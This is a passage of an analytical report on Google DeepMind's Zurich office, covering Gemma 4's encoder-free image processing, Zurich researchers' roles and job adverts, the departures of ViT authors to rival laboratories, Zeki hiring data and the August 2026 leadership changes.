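| OmniDocBench | up to 280 | 0.269 | 0.408 | 0.307 |

With 280 vectors, the 12B model reads documents less accurately than E4B, a much smaller model that has an encoder, possibly because the single matrix has to compress each patch before any part of the network has interpreted it, so small print gets lost. The three models also differ in other ways, so this is not a controlled comparison. On MMMU Pro, a test of university-level questions with pictures, the lower resolution reduces the 12B model's score by only 1.4 points.

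Harwath and colleagues studied what replaced the encoder in the 12B model. They gave the model 797 photographs, each with no caption, the correct caption or captions from other photographs, and compared the image vectors after each of the 48 layers. The similarity between these vectors stayed close to 1, where 1 means identical, up to layer 12 and then fell quickly. The first quarter of the network therefore processes the image almost independently of the text, much as a separate encoder would.

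They then forced the separation on 1,142 questions that require a picture, a sound recording and a text together, running each input through the early layers alone and combining the results only afterwards. The model was as accurate as when it processed everything together from the first layer. As standalone encoders, the early layers were competitive on some tasks but worse than much smaller dedicated encoders on others.

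Gemma 4 12B's language model has therefore learned to do the encoding itself. The model still turns patches into vectors the way ViT does, but it no longer needs a separately trained encoder, the component where Zurich's published contribution is clearest. If Google extends the design to its other models, SigLIP and its successors will matter less to Gemma.

### Researchers and their roles

Technical reports are much better evidence about the models than about which offices worked on them. The byline of the first Gemini report is just "Gemini Team, Google". The Gemma 4 report names about 75 core contributors and many others, but doesn't list their offices or roles.

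Some of the names also appear in Zurich's earlier work. The core contributors include Tolstikhin, the first author of MLP-Mixer, and Olivier Bachem, who co-wrote the study of disentangled representations with Locatello. Steiner and André Susano Pinto, two of PaliGemma's main authors, are also listed, as is Michael Tschannen, a frequent co-author of Lucic and Gelly. None of the five ViT authors who had worked on BiT in Zurich is on either list, and some of them had left Google by then. The overlap suggests that people from the Zurich research circle still work on Gemma, but it doesn't show where they are based, because researchers move between offices and often write papers with colleagues elsewhere.

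Staff pages can fill part of this gap. The most useful is Léonard Hussenot's, which gives a location of "Zürich (& often Paris)". Hussenot leads the Gemma post-training team and also worked on post-training for several versions of Gemini and of Bard, Google's earlier chatbot. The page is undated, but Hussenot is a core contributor to Gemma 4, so the connection with Gemma is recent. The page is the strongest evidence that someone in Zurich has a leading role in one of Google's current model families. It doesn't show that the whole team is there, and the mention of Paris suggests that it may not be.

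Lucic's role is at least as important, but the link to Zurich is weaker. According to the Google Research page, Lucic co-leads Gemini's work on video and on video with sound. Lucic has a doctorate from ETH Zurich and wrote many papers with Gelly, but the description of the current job mentions no office. The page may also be out of date.

Google's audio work is even harder to trace to Zurich. The office has worked on audio for years, and the older Google Research page mentions software that identifies music playing nearby. Google's best-known recent audio product is Audio Overviews, a feature of its research tool NotebookLM that turns a user's documents into a spoken conversation. In October 2024 Pichai told staff that it had gone viral, but he did not say who had made it or where.

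### What Google DeepMind is hiring for in Zurich

Job adverts name a city and describe the work in detail, but they don't show that anyone was hired. In early 2026 Google DeepMind advertised for a software engineer in Zurich to join the team that personalises the Gemini app. The engineer would help the app recognise which facts about a user are relevant and use them appropriately. The work would involve changing the Gemini models as well as the app.

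Two other adverts, Google DeepMind's undated *Research Engineer, Multimodal* and Google's *Research Scientist, Frontier AI, DeepMind* (2026), are for multimodal research posts in Zurich. For the second post, Google asks for 15 years' experience of leading research and a background in training large multimodal models. It posted that advert in June 2026, the same month it offered buyouts to other Swiss staff, which fits the report that the buyouts excluded DeepMind.

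Google DeepMind and the rest of Google also both seem to have safety jobs in Zurich. Google DeepMind's *Research Scientist, Gemini Safety* (2026) describes a team responsible for the safety and fairness of the latest Gemini models. The researcher would do post-training on text, images, video and audio, make Gemini harder to manipulate into dangerous uses, and design tests for unsafe behaviour. According to the advert, several products, including the Gemini app and Search, use the team's work. In August, Google was also advertising a more junior engineering post in Zurich, *Software Engineer III, Generative AI Safety* (2026), which it listed under Google and not DeepMind.

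These adverts are better evidence for safety work in Zurich than the published research is. Lucic's list includes papers on related problems, mostly in image recognition. One, from 2021, examined calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. The newest models, especially those without convolutions, were among the best calibrated, and neither their size nor the amount of pre-training fully explained this. Another paper introduced a way to reduce bias in a trained model without retraining it. This work is useful for reliability and fairness, but it does not directly address how to stop a chatbot from helping with an attack.

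The evidence that the Zurich office worked on Gemini 4, the newest generation, is only circumstantial. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists Gemini 4 Argon, with an entry last updated on 13 October 2026. Hassabis had mentioned progress on Gemini 4 in August, in Pichai and Hassabis's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, so Google DeepMind was recruiting for Gemini in Zurich at about the time it was developing the model. Some of the office's staff probably worked on it, but no public document seems to name them or describe what they did.

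## Departures to rival laboratories: named moves and hiring data

At least seven Google DeepMind researchers joined new Zurich offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, the first three in December 2024 and the rest in 2025. Google DeepMind was advertising for multimodal researchers in the city at the time. Announcements by the researchers and their new employers document these moves well. The number of less prominent colleagues who left is harder to establish, because the only large count of departures covers all of Google DeepMind.

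### From Google to OpenAI to Meta

Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai, three of ViT's main authors, were the first to leave. The news came out on 4 December 2024, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires three Google DeepMind researchers for multimodal AI work*. Greater Zurich Area's *OpenAI opens subsidiary in Zurich* reports that OpenAI told its staff in an internal memo that the three would lead a new Zurich office, and that they came from DeepMind's office in the city. *Scaling Vision Transformers*, which they wrote with Neil Houlsby, supports this by giving "Google Research, Brain Team, Zürich" as the address of all four authors.

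OpenAI already had offices in Dublin, London, Paris and Brussels, but they did less work on new technology, according to heise online's *OpenAI opens office in Switzerland*. OpenAI wanted the Zurich office to start with multimodal research, the field the three had worked in at Google.

The three stayed at OpenAI for less than seven months. On 26 June 2025, SiliconANGLE's *Meta reportedly recruits four former OpenAI researchers to its superintelligence lab* (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Meta had hired all three. According to OODA Loop's *Meta Poaches Three OpenAI Researchers*, an OpenAI spokeswoman confirmed that they had left, and Beyer confirmed that they were going to Meta. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had been offering some researchers $100 million after the company's latest model disappointed. The Decoder reported that Beyer denied getting a signing bonus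 of that size and said he would remain in Zurich. OpenAI, not Google, lost the researchers this time, but the move shows how little a Zurich researcher now has to give up to change employers, since Beyer had worked for three of the largest AI developers within a year without leaving the city.

### Anthropic and Microsoft

Houlsby, who co-wrote *Scaling Vision Transformers* with the other three, left soon after them. On 13 February 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that Houlsby would lead its new Zurich office (Davies, 2025, *Anthropic poaches Google DeepMind talent to lead new European office*). Davies says Houlsby spent ten years at Google DeepMind, but the merged laboratory was less than two years old, so most of that time must have been at Google Brain. Houlsby said the Zurich team was working on Claude's multimodal capabilities.

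Anthropic confirmed the appointment later that year in an announcement about its European expansion, describing "a small research-focused office in Zurich led by AI scientist Neil Houlsby". The office also works on infrastructure for large language models, according to Greater Zurich Area. In May 2026 Anthropic (2026) still listed Zurich among its European offices but did not say who ran it.

Matthias Minderer, another ViT author, went to Microsoft AI together with Marco Tagliasacchi and Zalán Borsos. In statements quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft AI CEO headhunted 3 former colleagues from Google DeepMind*, each claimed to be a founding member of the company's new Zurich office. The article is undated, but it mentions other people Microsoft had hired from DeepMind "last December", almost certainly December 2024, so it most likely dates from early 2025.

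Tagliasacchi and Borsos had helped create NotebookLM's Audio Overviews feature, whose origins are unclear from Google's announcements. Their choice of office makes it more likely that some of that work took place in Zurich, though Windows Central doesn't report where they worked before. Minderer's undated personal page, *Matthias Minderer*, still lists Microsoft AI in Zurich as the current employer. Microsoft was also trying to expand the office in January 2026, when it advertised for a multimodal researcher there (*Member of Technical Staff, AI Multimodal*, 2026).

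People have also moved in the other direction. Michael Tschannen spent a year with Brain Zurich, then two years working on computer vision at Apple's Zurich office before returning to Google. Tschannen gives "Google DeepMind Zurich" as the current workplace in *Michael Tschannen*, and is also on the Gemma 4 list. This is one of the few direct links between that model and someone who names Zurich as their office.

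### What became of the twelve ViT authors

Houlsby and Weissenborn did not say which ViT author worked in which city, so the table gives a city only where a research paper supports it. Beyer, Houlsby, Kolesnikov and Zhai listed Zurich on papers from both before and after ViT. Gelly listed Zurich on a paper in 2019, so Zurich is probable for 2020 too. A blank means that no reliable source was found, and a blank under "employer" is not evidence that someone stayed at Google.

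| Author | City in 2020 | Latest documented employer | Date of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexey Dosovitskiy | | Recursive Superintelligence (co-founder) | May 2026 |
| Lucas Beyer | Zurich | Meta | June 2025 |
| Alexander Kolesnikov | Zurich | Meta | June 2025 |
| Dirk Weissenborn | | | |
| Xiaohua Zhai | Zurich | Meta | June 2025 |
| Thomas Unterthiner | | | |
| Mostafa Dehghani | | | |
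| Matthias Minderer | | Microsoft AI, Zurich | Undated, 2025 or later |
| Georg Heigold | | | |
| Sylvain Gelly | Zurich (probably) | | |
| Jakob Uszkoreit | | Inceptive (co-founder) | Undated, 2021 or later |
| Neil Houlsby | Zurich | Anthropic, Zurich | 2025 |

At least seven of the twelve have left Google, including all four whose Zurich address is certain. The departures of those four were announced within ten weeks of each other.

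Uszkoreit left much earlier, for reasons unrelated to the competition over chatbots. In 2021 he co-founded Inceptive, which applies deep learning to biology (Applied Machine Learning Days, *Jakob Uszkoreit*). Dosovitskiy joined Inceptive in February 2024 (EML Munich, *Alexey Dosovitskiy*). By May 2026 he had co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up that aims to build AI able to improve itself (The Next Web, 2026; GV, *Recursive Superintelligence*).

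There seems to be no public record of where Gelly or Olivier Bousquet, who led Brain Zurich, works now. Bousquet's Google Research profile still describes his old job at Brain, so it is more than three years out of date. He may still be at Google DeepMind, or may have left without an announcement.

### How many people are leaving

The largest count comes from Zeki Data, a British data company that shared its analysis with Fortune. According to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), Zeki used public information in August 2026 to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. It included research scientists, research engineers and machine-learning engineers, but not managers, executives, interns or non-technical staff. People who publish little about their careers may be missing.

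Zeki found that Google DeepMind made 49% of such hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23 but only 18.6% in 2025–26. No other large AI laboratory lost as much of its share in any region.

Increased hiring by competitors probably doesn't explain all of the fall in Google DeepMind's share of hiring in the region, from 49% to 18.6%. Zeki estimates that hiring across the sector has grown by 23% a year since 2022. If the region grew at the same rate, total hiring there would have been about 1.86 times as large after three years, and 18.6% of it would equal about 35% of the original total. On that rough estimate, Google DeepMind hired almost 30% fewer people in the region than before.

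The laboratory is still growing, but it gained only about two people for every one who left in the third quarter of 2026, down from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023. Its research and engineering staff have grown by about 27% a year, compared with 97% at OpenAI and 152% at Anthropic, which both started much smaller. In 2025 Meta hired three people for each departure, OpenAI 5.7 and Anthropic 22.

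The ratio probably did fall, since the regional share also dropped, but the size of the fall from 12 to 2 is uncertain. Google merged Brain with DeepMind in the starting quarter, and Nolan doesn't explain how Zeki handled the merger. If Zeki counted Brain's staff as new arrivals, that made the first ratio much higher than ordinary hiring would have. The last quarter was also unfinished when Zeki collected its data.

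Of those who left in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Zeki also reports a "net loss" in language models and multimodal systems, Zurich's main field, because 19.2% of leavers specialised in them, compared with 15.6% of new staff. The share of such specialists fell, but their number probably did not. With two arrivals for each departure, 100 leavers would include 19 of these specialists and 200 newcomers would include 31.

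The published figures don't separate Zurich from the rest of the region, which includes DeepMind's original base in London. The seven named moves to rival Zurich offices are almost certainly missing from the destination figures too, because they happened before August 2025. Zeki's data therefore can't show whether Zurich lost a larger share of its staff than other offices. The closest comparison is between two papers, ViT and AlphaFold2, which describes DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. Zeki found that 13 of AlphaFold2's 29 authors (45%) had left. At least seven of ViT's twelve authors (58%) have left, but with so few authors, two fewer departures would have put its share below AlphaFold2's.

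### Why they leave

Nolan interviewed three current and two former DeepMind employees for that article. They blamed the departures on large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, low morale, frustration over Google's position in the AI race, and the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet gone public. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), published earlier the same month, contains similar complaints. One engineer described working 60-hour weeks for long periods. Neither article identifies any of these people as working in Zurich.

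The financial explanation fits much of the data. Anthropic and OpenAI, which together took 39% of recent leavers, could offer shares that might rise sharply when the companies went public. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* also credits them with this advantage. But Meta and Microsoft have been public for years, so anyone who went there must have had other reasons, perhaps higher pay. According to one of Nolan's engineers, Google has responded by giving some staff large retention and share bonuses.

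Low morale explains the Zurich departures less well, because most of the problems staff described came later. Gemini 3.5 Pro missed its release dates in the summer of 2026, more than a year after the Zurich researchers had left. The dispute over Google's April 2026 contract with the Pentagon also came after they left. Alex Turner, a member of DeepMind's safety team, gave that dispute as the reason for resigning in June.

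Google DeepMind's turn towards products fits the dates better. It began around the merger, and a former engineer told Nolan that people who had joined a research laboratory "suddenly" had to build products for Google. Most of the researchers known to have left Zurich had joined before then and had built their reputations on published research. Yet their new employers also sell AI products, and Houlsby went to Anthropic to improve Claude, so a dislike of product work in itself seems unlikely to explain the departures.

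Tighter publishing rules may also have mattered. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced a stricter internal review and held back some sensitive papers on generative AI for six months. Staff found it harder to publish work that revealed commercially useful techniques or weaknesses in Google's products. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could still contribute to research outside the company. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, points out that the laboratory's hiring position worsened as it tightened the rules.

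Such limits would have been a real change for Brain Zurich's former members, who had released many of their models and much of their code. But OpenAI and Anthropic had hired their four Zurich researchers before the report appeared, so the limits could have influenced those moves only if DeepMind had introduced them, or staff had expected them, several months before the report. OpenAI and Anthropic also keep many details of their models secret, so moving there is not an obvious way to publish more.

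The researchers who left have said little about why. Houlsby and the three who joined Microsoft spoke with enthusiasm about their new jobs and did not criticise Google, as one would expect in a job announcement. Their moves all offered the chance to build a new team, in most cases probably without moving house. Axios notes that companies want leading researchers partly because they attract others, which would explain why OpenAI and Anthropic opened their Zurich offices with a few well-known people in charge. The chance to build a team explains the Zurich moves better than the complaints of 2026 do, but the evidence for it is circumstantial.

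Google did not respond to Nolan's questions about Zeki's findings. For the earlier article, a spokesperson said that people regularly moved between technology companies and that Google was focused on attracting those who shared DeepMind's mission. Such moves are common in the industry, but they don't explain why Google DeepMind's share of European hiring fell so far.

### New leadership in August 2026

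Those who stayed in Zurich have a new leader. On 5 August 2026 Demis Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind day to day and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over and reports directly to Sundar Pichai. According to Pichai and Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu is responsible for Gemini, the Gemini app and the laboratory's main AI research. Those areas cover most of the work Google DeepMind has advertised in Zurich.

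On the same day, Jeff Dean, the laboratory's chief scientist, left to start a company called Discovery Loop with Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals. Pichai's message mentioned only Dean and Ghemawat, as The Next Web's *Google named the new boss of Gemini 4* points out. Dean and Vinyals had jointly led Gemini's technical work, and Le had co-founded Google Brain. A Google spokesperson said that the leadership change and the departures were unrelated, according to Axios's *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

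Kavukcuoglu works in Mountain View and Hassabis in London. Three engineers told Nolan that this continued a gradual shift of power to California. Google disputed that and said DeepMind would keep its own leadership and freedom in research. Neither side mentioned Zurich, which was never the laboratory's headquarters, and the change may affect staff there less than those in London.

Google can still persuade some former Brain researchers to return. Three weeks after the reshuffle, Barret Zoph became a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind, according to The Next Web's *Barret Zoph is going back to Google*. Zoph had spent six years at Google Brain before leaving for OpenAI and then co-founding the start-up Thinking Machines Lab.
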